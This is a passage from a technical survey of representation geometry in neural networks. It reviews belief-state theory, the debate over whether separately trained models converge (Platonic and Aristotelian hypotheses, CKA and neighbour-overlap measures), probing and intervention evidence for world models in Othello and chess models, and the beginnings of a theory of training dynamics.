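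Conversations in which researchers know the hidden variable are a partial substitute. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, an assistant recommends one of three flights in each of five rounds and then learns which flight the user preferred. The user has fixed but hidden preferences about price, duration, stops and departure time, so the correct belief after each round follows from Bayes' rule. Probes recovered these beliefs from a version of Gemma-2 9B trained to imitate an ideal Bayesian assistant. They were less accurate on a version trained on the user's actual choices. Researchers found no sign of the beliefs in the original model, whose recommendations were close to random. This is consistent with the theory, which concerns good predictors, but it shows that a pretrained model need not represent a belief just because the text contains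 the evidence for it.

Testing for belief states on real text would require more than labels for a hidden variable. If annotators marked who is speaking at each point in a novel, their labels would give the true state, but a belief state consists of the probability of each possible speaker given only the words so far. Researchers would have to estimate those probabilities without using the model under study. As a first step, Jerpelea proposes choosing a variable such as syntax, measuring how it changes from one token to the next in a training corpus, and using the result to predict the geometry in a model such as OLMo. The most informative passages would be those that stay ambiguous for several sentences, because the belief state then lies far from every corner of the simplex and a label for the most likely state cannot replace it.

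## Whether separately trained models arrive at the same geometry

The circle of months appears in GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which three companies trained separately. A shape that many models share needs a general explanation, such as the statistics of language or the demands of prediction, while a shape found in only one model may be an accident of its training. Shared geometry could also allow a monitoring tool built for one model to work on another.

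Researchers have mostly studied this question with representational similarity scores, which compare how two models arrange the same inputs. Each score summarizes hundreds or thousands of inputs, so it gives little information about any single circle or curve.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) started the current debate. It holds that neural networks trained with different objectives and on different data, even different kinds of data such as text and images, are converging to "a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". The name compares text and images to the shadows in Plato's cave, which are all that the prisoners there see of real things.

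Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places. Models that did well on more of 19 test tasks arranged the photographs more like one another. They then gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to vision models and the images' captions to language models, and compared the two arrangements. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled a vision model's arrangement of the images.

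"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks narrows the choice. Larger models are more likely to reach the best representation available. Deep networks also tend towards simple solutions, which narrows the choice further.

Huh and colleagues also prove convergence in an idealised world made up of separate events, each with exactly one image and one description. A model learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs drawn at random. In the best such model, the dot product of two observations' vectors equals their pointwise mutual information (PMI) plus a constant. Because images and descriptions match one to one, two images co-occur exactly as often as their descriptions do. The image model and the text model therefore have the same dot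 products, distances and angles.

This is close to the earlier account of word statistics, extended to images. The one-to-one assumption is strong, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge. A caption leaves out most of what is in an image, and it's hard to see what picture would convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

### Two measures that can disagree

Huh and colleagues measured similarity by nearest-neighbour overlap. For each input, they found the *k* = 10 inputs closest to it in each model, counted how many appeared on both lists, and divided by *k*. The score is the average over all inputs.

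The main alternative is centred kernel alignment (CKA). One subtracts the average activation in each model and makes a table of the dot products between all pairs of inputs. If K and L are the two tables,

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

This is the cosine similarity of the two tables, each treated as a long list of numbers. It equals 1 when the arrangements are identical up to rotation and overall size.

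Suppose two models place six inputs on a line, in three tight pairs, and the second model has the first two pairs the other way round:

| Inputs | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| A1, A2 | 0, 1 | 10, 11 |
| B1, B2 | 10, 11 | 0, 1 |
| C1, C2 | 20, 21 | 20, 21 |

Every input's nearest neighbour is still its partner, so the overlap is 1 when *k* = 1. CKA is only 0.25, because it depends mostly on the large distances between pairs, and those have changed. When *k* = 2, the overlap drops to 0.5, because each input's second neighbour differs between the two models.

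If we matched the six inputs at random, both the overlap with *k* = 1 and CKA would average 0.2, so the CKA score of 0.25 is barely better than chance.

In Huh and colleagues' data, the highest overlap between a vision model and a language model was 0.16, compared with about 0.01 by chance. They left open whether this counts as strong or weak alignment. They had tried CKA first and found only "a very weak trend", even among models of the same kind. They argued that CKA is too strict, because exactly how dissimilar two unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter.

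### How scale inflates the scores

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can score higher on similarity measures without being more alike. One reason is that the chance level of CKA grows with width, the number of dimensions in a representation. For 1,024 points of random noise, it is about 0.16 in 192 dimensions and 0.89 in 8,192. Real activations vary along fewer directions than noise does, so their chance levels are lower, but they still tend to rise with width. The chance level of nearest-neighbour overlap is *k*/(*n* − 1) for *k* neighbours and *n* inputs, whatever the model.

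The other reason is depth. Researchers don't know in advance which layers of two models correspond, so they usually compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, which raises the highest score expected by chance.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the captions, so that each image has the wrong one, and repeating the whole comparison many times. If *c* is the score that only 5 percent of the shuffled comparisons exceed, the calibrated score is

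(*s* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

or zero if the original score *s* is below *c*. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 Wikipedia images. Before calibration, CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with how capable the language model was. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45. For nearest-neighbour overlap, it stayed near 0.85. Models agreed about which inputs were close together, but not about how close they were.

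Gröger and colleagues therefore propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, under which networks converge only to shared local neighbourhoods. This is a weaker claim than the Platonic hypothesis, because two models with the same distances must also have the same neighbours. However, a correlation of 0.45 is still some evidence of a global trend, and they report little evidence for global convergence but do not claim to have refuted it.

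### How fine the agreement is

How local a nearest-neighbour comparison is depends on the number of inputs. Among 1,024 images, the ten nearest neighbours of a photograph of a car may include any kind of wheeled vehicle. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, looked for neighbours in much larger collections. With 15 million images and captions, the overlap between the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The nearest neighbour might now be a car in the same pose for the vision model and a caption about the same make of car for the language model. Pairs of models of the same kind still had an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in collections of this size.

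When Koepke and colleagues set *k* to 1 percent of the collection's size, the overlap between vision and language models stayed stable as the collection grew. They conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organise the details differently. They also tested 55 language models and found that, among recent ones, those with higher scores on reasoning benchmarks no longer aligned better with vision models. Higher scores on benchmarks closer to plain text prediction still went with better alignment to some extent.

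One of their results fits this conclusion less well. On ImageNet photographs with long captions, they correlated the distances in one model with those in another. Across all photographs, the agreement between vision and language models was 51 to 58 percent of that between two vision models. Within single categories, where the differences should be finest, it was 77 to 85 percent.

The agreement between language models is much stronger. Distances between captions within a category had almost the same order in six models from different families, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. This is the best evidence here that separately trained language models share a detailed geometry, at least for descriptions of images.

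Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that keeping *k* at 10 while the collection grows changes what the overlap measures, because the ten nearest neighbours are then much closer. This explains at least part of the fall. When they enlarged a set of images from 256 to 16,384, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. For four pairs of Pythia-410M models trained with different random seeds, the overlap hardly changed. The two studies are compatible. Vision and language models do not agree at every scale, as they would if they had the same geometry.

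### Relations, distances and the limits of calibration

Gröger and colleagues compared a local measure of which inputs are near each other with global measures of distance, so the measures differed both in scale and in whether they used distances. In September 2026, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate these two differences. It used a global measure that ignores distances, the share of links that two models' minimum spanning trees have in common. A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs.

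On the same 204 pairs of models, the tree overlap rose with model size even after calibration, and its rank correlation with nearest-neighbour overlap was 0.968. You and colleagues then gave each shared link less weight the more the two models disagreed about its length. The weight is e^(−*m*/τ), where *m* is the difference between the logarithms of the two lengths and τ is the tolerance. At a tolerance of 1, the neighbour score kept 85.6 percent of its value and the tree score kept 83.0 percent. At 0.01, they kept 5.8 and 5.5 percent.

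The last two numbers are weaker evidence than they look, because at that tolerance a mismatch of just 5 percent reduces a link's weight to less than 0.01. Lengths that differed by about 17 percent on average would produce roughly the pattern observed. The better evidence is that the trend with model size also flattened as the tolerance shrank. You et al. conclude that models converge in their local and global relations, but much less in their distances.

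Shi and colleagues replied in October that the tree is a poor test of global structure, because a minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. In the example of three pairs, three of the tree's five links join partners, and the other two connect different pairs. Only the three links between partners remain after the swap, so the tree overlap is 0.6 even though the global layout has changed. In real vision and language models, about 88 percent of the shared links joined nearest neighbours. The remaining links matched more often than chance, but there was no established trend with model size.

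They also questioned the calibration that had removed the global trend. The chance level of CKA differs between layers because it depends on how many directions a layer's activations vary along. A threshold set by shuffling the captions and taking the highest score over all layers therefore mostly reflects the layer with the highest chance level, which may not be the layer where the models are most alike.

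Suppose a small model scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.10, and a larger one scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.30. Their calibrated scores are 0.33 and 0.29, so the order has reversed. Shi and colleagues found this effect in several families of language models. The table gives the rank correlation between CKA and model size:

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
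| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the model, the calibrated trend kept its direction in all four families. Global convergence therefore remains possible, but this result does not establish it. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend. Calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum also reversed the LLaMA-1 trend, which they had not expected.

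Huh and colleagues capped extreme activation values before comparing models, a choice that may matter even more. Shi and colleagues tested its effect at the middle layer of the BLOOMZ models. With the cap, both measures rose with model size, with correlations of 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap. Without it, both fell, with correlations of −1.00 and −0.92. This result covers only one model family, but it casts doubt on the trend in neighbour overlap that both the Platonic and the Aristotelian hypotheses rely on.

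Shi and colleagues explain the conflicting conclusions by arranging the measures in a lattice, from strict at the top to lenient at the bottom. Agreement on all distances is at the top and implies agreement on everything below it, including neighbours and spanning trees. Agreement on neighbours does not imply agreement on spanning trees, or vice versa. The Platonic claim is that models agree on all distances, but its main evidence comes from lenient measures near the bottom of the lattice.

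Distances in two models could also have the same order but different scales. The models would then have the same neighbours and the same tree but a lower CKA. Shi and colleagues prove that two common training objectives differ in this way in a simplified setting. In real vision and language models, allowing for such a change of scale explained only about 0.1 percent or less of the mismatch beyond what a straight-line fit explained, so the models differ in which inputs are further apart.

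### What the models might be converging to

PMI is an awkward candidate for the common endpoint. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, object that PMI may differ between data sets, that a few thousand dimensions may not be enough to reproduce it for billions of inputs, and that language models do not train on the objective in the proof. They propose that models share a list of which attributes each object has. In their account,

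activation = Σ (strength × direction) + noise

where the sum runs over the object's attributes. The attributes are the same for every model, but the strengths, directions and noise are not.

This would explain why models agree better about near neighbours than about large distances. Suppose every object has ten attributes of equal strength, each attribute has its own direction at right angles to the others, and every activation has length 1. Two terriers that share eight attributes have a dot product of 0.8. A terrier might share two attributes with a spoon and one with a car, for dot products of 0.2 and 0.1. Errors of about 0.1 could easily change whether the spoon or the car is closer, but the other terrier would still be the nearest.

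Bangachev and colleagues tested the idea on 30 representations (435 pairs) from text, image and joint image-text models of up to 4 billion parameters. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each representation and compared the dictionary entries instead of the raw activations. The neighbour overlap was usually higher than with raw activations, especially between images and text. This is only moderate support for shared attributes, because they also removed entries that were active on more than 10 percent of the inputs, which may raise the overlap by itself. Subtracting the average activation raised the overlap for every pair, much as it revealed the arrangement of the four seasons at the start.

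In a comparison of how language models and text embedding models arrange common English words, the overlap was higher for more frequent words. Its decline for rarer words was roughly proportional to 1/√(frequency), the rate at which sampling error grows as data become scarcer. Part of the disagreement between models may therefore be noise that more training data would reduce.

### Shared data, shared training or a shared world

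Shared data could explain much of the agreement between language models. Most of them learn from overlapping collections of web text, and word counts alone can produce the circle of months. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that words on related topics clustered together in three of four models, but synonyms that look different did so in only one, Mistral. Words on the same topic often occur together, so this pattern fits shared co-occurrence statistics better than a shared representation of meaning, though the study treats the question as open.

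Shared training methods can also create agreement that the data do not require. Shi and colleagues studied a linear autoencoder, a network that compresses its input with one matrix and rebuilds it with another. Any invertible matrix can transform the compressed version without changing the output, as long as the second matrix is adjusted to undo the transformation. Under plain gradient descent, the random starting weights largely determine which version a run learns. None of 48 pairs of such runs matched closely in neighbours, distances or CKA, however many training examples they had. With weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, runs agreed reliably from about 4,000 examples. In more realistic image networks, separate runs could agree on neighbours even without weight decay, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

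The theory of belief states leaves the same freedom, since the data determine belief geometry only up to an invertible linear map. Two optimal predictors could therefore have a low CKA and different neighbours. A fairer test of the theory would check whether a linear map turns one model's activations into the other's. Many identifiability theorems, discussed in a later section, concern this kind of agreement.

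Huh and colleagues favour the explanation that models converge because their data come from the same world. The best evidence for this is the comparison between images and text, because the two kinds of data have so little else in common. They found, for instance, that the layout of colours is similar whether it is derived from neighbouring pixels in photographs, from language or from human perception. But the agreement between vision and language models is mostly coarse, and both kinds of data also reflect what people chose to photograph or write about. Architecture also seems to matter. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) found evidence of convergence among models that learn to predict the same environment, but also limits that depend on their design.

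Some critics accept the similarity but reject the conclusion. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that a match between two models does not determine what either represents. If a state occurs when the input shows a dog, and sometimes when it shows a horse in poor light, the correlation alone does not determine whether the state represents a dog or something that looks like one. The evidence is compatible with the weaker claim that models trained on large data sets develop similar useful structures. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) likewise accepts a common semantic structure but calls the Platonic interpretation of it unmotivated.

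The three explanations are hardest to separate for language models from different families, which agree most strongly but also have similar data, similar training and the same world behind their texts. Artificial languages allow researchers to vary these factors one at a time. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) trains small transformers on languages that share the upper rules of their grammar but differ in the lower ones, which are closer to the words. Belief propagation, an algorithm, computes the exact probabilities of the hidden grammatical symbols. If successive layers linearly encode its successive steps, researchers can calculate the models' common geometry in advance, as Shai and colleagues did for their fractal. Similarity between models trained on two such languages could not come from shared word statistics alone. Adding a third language with unrelated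 upper rules would show how much of the similarity comes from the architecture and training.

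## Whether geometry shows that a model has learned how the world is structured

Researchers often treat a shape in a model's activations as evidence that the model has learned something about the world, and not only about text. The reasoning usually goes as follows:

1. To predict data well, a model has to track the process that produces the data.
2. Trained models predict well.
3. Their activations mirror the process.
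4. The models have therefore learned how the process works and will use this in new cases.

Concluding that a model has learned how the world is structured requires more than some definitions of a world model do. *MetaOthello* (2026) describes a common working definition, under which a world model is any internal representation from which one could reconstruct the hidden state of the process. A network whose activations mirror the process meets this definition even if it never uses that structure. A stronger definition also requires the model to use the structure outside its training task.

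### What a predictor has to keep

The theory of belief states supports the first step for a predictor that gets every possible future right. Actual training tests only some predictions. In *Ontic State Recovery Through Prediction*, Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) calculate how much of a system's state a model must retain under such training. They fix a list of questions about the system, such as what a planet's position or velocity is, and define the system's state as the answers to all of them. The model receives some of the answers and learns to predict others.

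Suppose the state is a pair of numbers between 0 and 1. A model that only has to predict the first number can be perfect without keeping any trace of the second. A model that has to predict both their sum and their difference needs the whole pair, and if its error never exceeds 0.01, one can recover each number to within 0.02. The general result is

prediction error ≤ recovery error ≤ ω(2 × prediction error)

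Both errors are worst cases under the best possible readout. ω(r) is the largest difference between two states whose predicted quantities differ by at most r. When the targets are the sum and difference, ω(r) equals r. When the only target is the first number, ω(0) is 1, so even perfect prediction guarantees nothing about how well the whole state can be recovered.

Next-token prediction on varied text provides demanding targets only if the training data contain the continuations that distinguish one state from another. Zhang and colleagues show that a model with low error on recorded cases also has low error across the whole system if every possible case is close to a recorded one and the model's predictions change little in between.

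Even then, "recovery" only means that some function, however complicated, could reconstruct the state from the model's representation. If the representation also varies continuously with the state, under some technical conditions it preserves the topology of the state space. States that form a loop still form a loop, although distances and angles can change. The choice of questions also limits what counts as a state, much as data alone cannot identify a single generator.

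### Legal moves in ordinary and unusual games

Researchers can know the state of a board game exactly. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares. It never received the rules or a picture of the board. On new games, its most likely next move was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. Memorised games cannot explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02 percent when the researchers removed from the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible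 opening moves.

Testing only Othello-GPT's most likely move understates its errors, however. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) measured the probability that a move sampled from the model's output would be illegal. This probability rises over the game and reaches 7.1 percent at move 58.

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) applied a harder test to 24 chess models. It calls a model sound if the model chooses a legal move after every legal sequence of moves. On ordinary test games, the models with the largest training sets chose legal moves 99.75 to 99.98 percent of the time. Balogh and Jelasity then had each model play against a program that always picked the legal move after which the model gave the highest probability to some illegal reply.

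None of the models was sound. The program forced an illegal move in at least 97 percent of games against models trained on 10 million random games. It did so less often against one model trained on 16 million human games, in about 39 percent of games that started from familiar openings and 86 percent of those that started with 60 random legal moves.

Soundness is a strict standard because a single bad position is enough to fail it, and a program that searches for weaknesses will find more of them than ordinary play would. But many of the models also became unreliable as soon as a game passed 150 moves, the maximum length in their training data, even though the rules of chess don't change there. Trained models predict well on data that resemble their training data, but that is not enough to support the argument.

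### Maps that word statistics already contain

*Language Models Represent Space and Time* decoded coordinates and dates from Llama-2 models and called them "basic ingredients of a world model". *World Properties without World Models* repeated the analysis for places and historical figures with fixed word vectors, averaging the vectors of the words in each name. It also tried entity vectors, which give each Wikipedia article its own fixed vector, learned partly from the words around links to that article. The table shows how well linear probes did on new items:

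| Representation | Latitude / longitude (R²) | Median error, places | Year of death (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

The entity vectors have an advantage because they already specify which Springfield or which John Smith a name refers to, while a language model has to infer this. They still show that fixed associations can produce a high score.

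A high R² is also easier to reach than it seems. Predicting from only the country each place is in would give about 0.96, and predicting from only the century of each person's death would give almost 1. Within countries, the correlation between true and predicted latitude was 0.35 for Llama-2-7B and 0.06 for GloVe. Within centuries, no probe ordered people well. These probes therefore mostly recover the right country or century, which can largely be inferred from the words that appear around a name.

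When the probes had to predict places on a continent missing from their training data, every representation did worse than guessing the same location every time. This is weaker evidence against a map than it may appear, because a linear probe can fail this test even if the map is accurate. Karkada and colleagues showed that the maps are bent sheets, and that a linear probe predicts location from them by combining several waves. A combination that fits the continents in the training data can be badly wrong on a new one.

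Word vectors contain a map because nearby places tend to appear in similar texts, so they too reflect something about the world. The results do not show whether Llama-2's smaller errors come from richer associations of this kind or from something else, and an accurate probe alone is not enough to determine which.

### A board that the network has to compute

Associations between words are a poor explanation for Othello-GPT's representation of the board, because a disc can change colour many times after a player places it. Li and colleagues trained small nonlinear probes to read the contents of each square. The probes' error rate fell to 1.7 percent, compared with about 26 percent for the same probes on an untrained network. Linear probes do well only when the discs are labelled "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white.

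*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared both kinds of linear probe with a baseline that uses the placement of discs but ignores later colour changes. The probe for black and white did worse than this baseline, so its accuracy is not evidence that the network computes those changes. The probe for "mine" and "yours" achieved 92 percent of the possible improvement over the baseline.

Li and colleagues also adjusted the network's activations, from a middle layer onwards, until the probe decoded a different disc on one square. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions had an average of 0.12 errors per position, counting both wrong and missing moves, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. On boards that no legal game can reach, the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59. The second result is particularly strong because the training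 data contained no such boards, so the network could not have learned to associate them with particular moves. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) describes a simpler way to change the predictions, by adding a vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations.

These interventions also answer a philosophical objection. Landau and Keren argue that what a state represents depends on how later parts of the system use it, not only on what it correlates with. In Othello-GPT, later layers use the altered activation as a representation of a different board.

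Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, report that seven language models trained on Othello moves all learned the layout of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a consensus that OthelloGPT first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to find legal moves. But *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that interventions work mostly in the middle layers and early in the game. The paper suggests that the network may rely on surface statistics late in the game, when few continuations remain.

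The chess models give a less favourable result. Balogh and Jelasity found that when a model chose an illegal move, the move was usually also illegal on the board their probe decoded from the model. In the models with the largest training sets, the move was legal on the decoded board in only 2 to 19 percent of these cases. The correct board was available in the model but did not prevent the illegal move. They conclude that the decoded board plays no causal role in most of the models. However, they probed only the last layer, where the board is no longer needed if the model has already chosen a move. They did not edit the board in the middle layers, where the Othello interventions succeed.

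### Planets, boards and new tasks

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's learning carries over to new tasks by examining how it generalises from a few examples. Their main experiment recalls the difference between Kepler, who could predict the positions of planets, and Newton, whose law of gravity also applied to other problems. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on simulated paths of planets in 10 million solar systems. The model predicted positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999.

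The researchers then trained the model further to output the gravitational force on a planet. Newton's law says that

force = *G* × *m*₁ × *m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. For our own solar system, the model received the true force at 1 percent of the points, and its predictions for the others were poor. A simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities did well with the same amount of data.

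In a larger test, Vafa and colleagues trained the model on the strength of the force in thousands of systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted the model's outputs. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not involve distance.

One objection is that a model predicting positions does not need to track a light planet's mass, because that mass hardly affects the orbit, even though the force depends on it. In Zhang and colleagues' terms, the targets do not separate the states. But this cannot explain the failure in our own solar system, where the researchers had rescaled the forces on each planet, which removed the effect of its mass. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose paths depend on both masses.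 In the resulting formula, the force fell exponentially with distance and did not depend on the second mass.

It is also possible that the model contained the relevant quantities but the further training did not use them. The result shows only that a fairly small model, trained on coordinates alone, learned to predict accurately without generalising in line with Newton's law.

Othello is the more relevant case for geometry, because earlier work had found representations of the board in networks trained on the game. Vafa and colleagues assigned a random label, 0 or 1, to each board, trained a network on 100 examples, and repeated this 100 times. One score measures whether the network gives the same label to two sequences of moves that lead to the same board. A second measures whether its labels for sequences that lead to different boards differ as often as they should. For both scores, 1 is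 perfect and 0 is uninformative.

A transformer that had first learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 and 0.62. One that started from random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning the game had not helped. In four other architectures, learning the game raised the first score but lowered the second.

The networks tended to group different boards that allow the same next moves. When the researchers trained networks to output the board, many of the boards had errors that did not change which moves were legal. The researchers write that the networks often recover "enough of" the board to find the legal moves. This is consistent with the interventions of Li and colleagues, because a network can use the board to predict moves without relying on it when it learns something new.

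A model can also succeed in new cases without using a learned shape. In *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked language models to compare items in an order. With familiar items, such as countries ranked by population, the models were more accurate when the two items were further apart, as expected if they read the answer from positions along a line. With invented facts in the prompt, such as "Leo is taller than Max", they were less accurate when the items were further apart, as expected if each extra link added a chance of error. This reversal appeared in 15 of 18 models. When the models could reason step by step, 18 of 19 needed more reasoning for more distant pairs of new items. The geometry of familiar concepts is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will handle unfamiliar ones.

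### Identical outputs, different insides

Good predictions alone cannot show that a network has learned the structure behind the data if two networks can produce the same outputs in different ways. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with small networks that each draw one picture. Each network receives the coordinates of a pixel and outputs its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every input.

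Kumar and colleagues compared two networks that draw the same skull. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing their favourites among random variations. The researchers then trained a second network with the same architecture, starting from new random weights, to reproduce the skull using gradient descent, the usual training method. The pictures look identical, but the networks produce them differently. In the Picbreeder network, the left-right symmetry appears in early layers, and changing a single weight can open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, the symmetry appears only at the output, and changing any weight distorts the picture.

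Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of representation fractured and entangled. It is fractured because separate parts of the network handle what should be one concept, and entangled because parts that should be independent interfere with one another. They suspect that large language models have the same problem, which would make them worse at generalising where data are sparse. As behavioural evidence, they note, for example, that GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but failed with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. They acknowledge that such failures are harder to find in newer models, but argue that the representations inside may still be fractured and entangled.

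The contrast between the networks remained when the researchers tried PCA and when they changed the weights in random directions. This weakens the objection that the trained network only looks disorderly because they examined individual neurons, and that rotating its activations would reveal the symmetry. The comparison has other weaknesses. The people who used Picbreeder chose among variations for many generations, which favours networks whose variations look sensible. The trained network saw every pixel of a single picture, so it never had to generalise.

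The five-part experiments of Shai and colleagues show that ordinary training does not always lead to entanglement, at least for data made of separable parts. The experiments measured where the information lies, but did not test whether the network applied one shared mechanism to the three parts that followed the same kind of rule. A well-factored network could therefore still be fractured, with a separate mechanism for each of those parts.

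*Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) calculates how much two mechanisms for addition on a clock with *p* hours can differ even when they give exactly the same probabilities for every question. A lookup table stores a separate list of *p* scores for each of the *p*² pairs of numbers. Adding a constant to every score in a list doesn't change the probabilities, so the table's predictions can change in *p*²(*p* − 1) independent ways. A shared rule scores each proposed answer only by its difference from the correct one, so its predictions can change in *p* − 1 independent ways. When *p* is 5, these numbers are 100 and 4.

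This count does not show which mechanism a trained network has learned. A network trained to perfect accuracy with *p* = 5 and an untrained network both allowed all 100 changes. To tell mechanisms apart, a researcher has to propose one and test it with an intervention. Lžičař did this in transformers built from known programs. For intermediate steps, the correct description predicted the effect of an intervention almost perfectly, while the named alternatives had relative errors of at least 0.67. At the final output, 500 random descriptions did as well as the correct one, so an intervention close to the output may not distinguish between mechanisms.

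### When the inference is sound

The step from geometry to learned structure is justified under these conditions:

- The training data contain continuations that tell the relevant states apart, and the model predicts them well in unusual sequences too.
- The activations match the process better than the raw input, an untrained network or fixed word vectors do.
- Changing the represented state changes the output as the process would require. The evidence is stronger if the change comes well before the last layer and includes states that never occur in training.
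- The model also draws on the same representation in the new tasks that the claim is meant to cover.

Othello-GPT largely meets the conditions on matching and intervention for the task of naming legal moves. A separate test is needed to show that it would also use its representation of the board to judge which player is ahead. Researchers could test a language model's map by shifting a city's position inside the model and asking about the city's distance from other cities, its climate and its time zone. If all the answers changed to fit the new position, the model would be using the map to work them out. If only the stated coordinates changed, the probe would have found a fact that the model stores separately from other facts about the city.

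## What a theory of deep learning would have to explain about geometry

Shai and colleagues derive the belief geometry that the best possible predictor of a known process would represent. They use only the rule for updating beliefs, without referring to a network's starting weights or to gradient descent, the procedure that repeatedly changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The derivation therefore does not explain why training produces this geometry, in what order its parts appear, or when training ends with a different one.

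Training sometimes produces representations that differ from those a theory of ideal prediction describes. In Farrugia-Roberts's longest run, the activations came close to the exact beliefs and then moved away from them. The networks that read hidden strings of brackets stored the whole string, though two counts would probably have been enough. A theory of training would have to predict these deviations.

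### Learning mechanics

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a theory of training is emerging, which it calls learning mechanics. The name refers to the branches of physics that describe how objects move under forces. In a network, the weights move through the space of possible weights, and gradients play the role of forces. Simon and Karkada, two of the paper's coauthors, also worked on the theory of word embeddings described earlier.

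They set seven requirements for the theory. It should start from the training procedure, make quantitative statements and pass simple experimental tests. It should describe training, hidden representations and final weights together, and be simple enough to give insight. It should also be useful to engineers and state where it stops working. They are optimistic mainly because researchers choose the architecture, data, loss and update rule, and can record every weight and activation. The problem is hard because the interactions are complex.

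Simon and colleagues also offer to put four common assumptions of interpretability research on a mathematical footing:

- Linearity: features correspond to directions in activation space.
- Locality: a feature or mechanism sits in a particular part of the network.
- Sparsity: each feature matters for only a small fraction of inputs.
- Compositionality: complicated computations are built out of simpler, modular ones.

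A theory of training could show when each assumption holds, when it fails, and whether it follows from the data and the update rule.

Three of their ten open problems directly concern geometry. The first is to find the statistics of natural data that determine what a network learns, which may differ between models or between stages of training. The second is to define "feature" precisely, which nobody has yet done. The third is to determine in what sense, and across what range of models, differently trained models learn similar representations. The dispute over the Platonic Representation Hypothesis showed how much the answer depends on the measure of similarity.

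### Two modes in a linear network

The simplest case with a full solution is the deep linear network, which has several layers but no nonlinear functions between them. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) splits the relation between inputs and outputs into modes. Each mode links one pattern in the inputs to one pattern in the outputs, with a strength *s*.

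Suppose a network with one hidden layer should output (2, 1) for "cat" and (1, 2) for "dog". One mode contains what the two animals share, the output (1.5, 1.5), and has strength 3. The other contains the difference between them and has strength 1. If *a* and *b* measure how strongly the two weight matrices carry a mode, gradient descent on the squared error gives

τ d*a*/d*t* = *b*(*s* − *ab*)  and  τ d*b*/d*t* = *a*(*s* − *ab*)

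where τ sets the pace of learning. When *a* and *b* start out equal, their product *u* = *ab* follows

τ d*u*/d*t* = 2*u*(*s* − *u*)

The mode grows in proportion to its current size, so it stays near zero for a while, rises quickly, and levels off at *s*. The exact solution is

*u*(*t*) = *s*e^(2*st*/τ) / (e^(2*st*/τ) − 1 + *s*/*u*₀)

With τ = 1 and a starting value *u*₀ of 0.001, training proceeds as follows:

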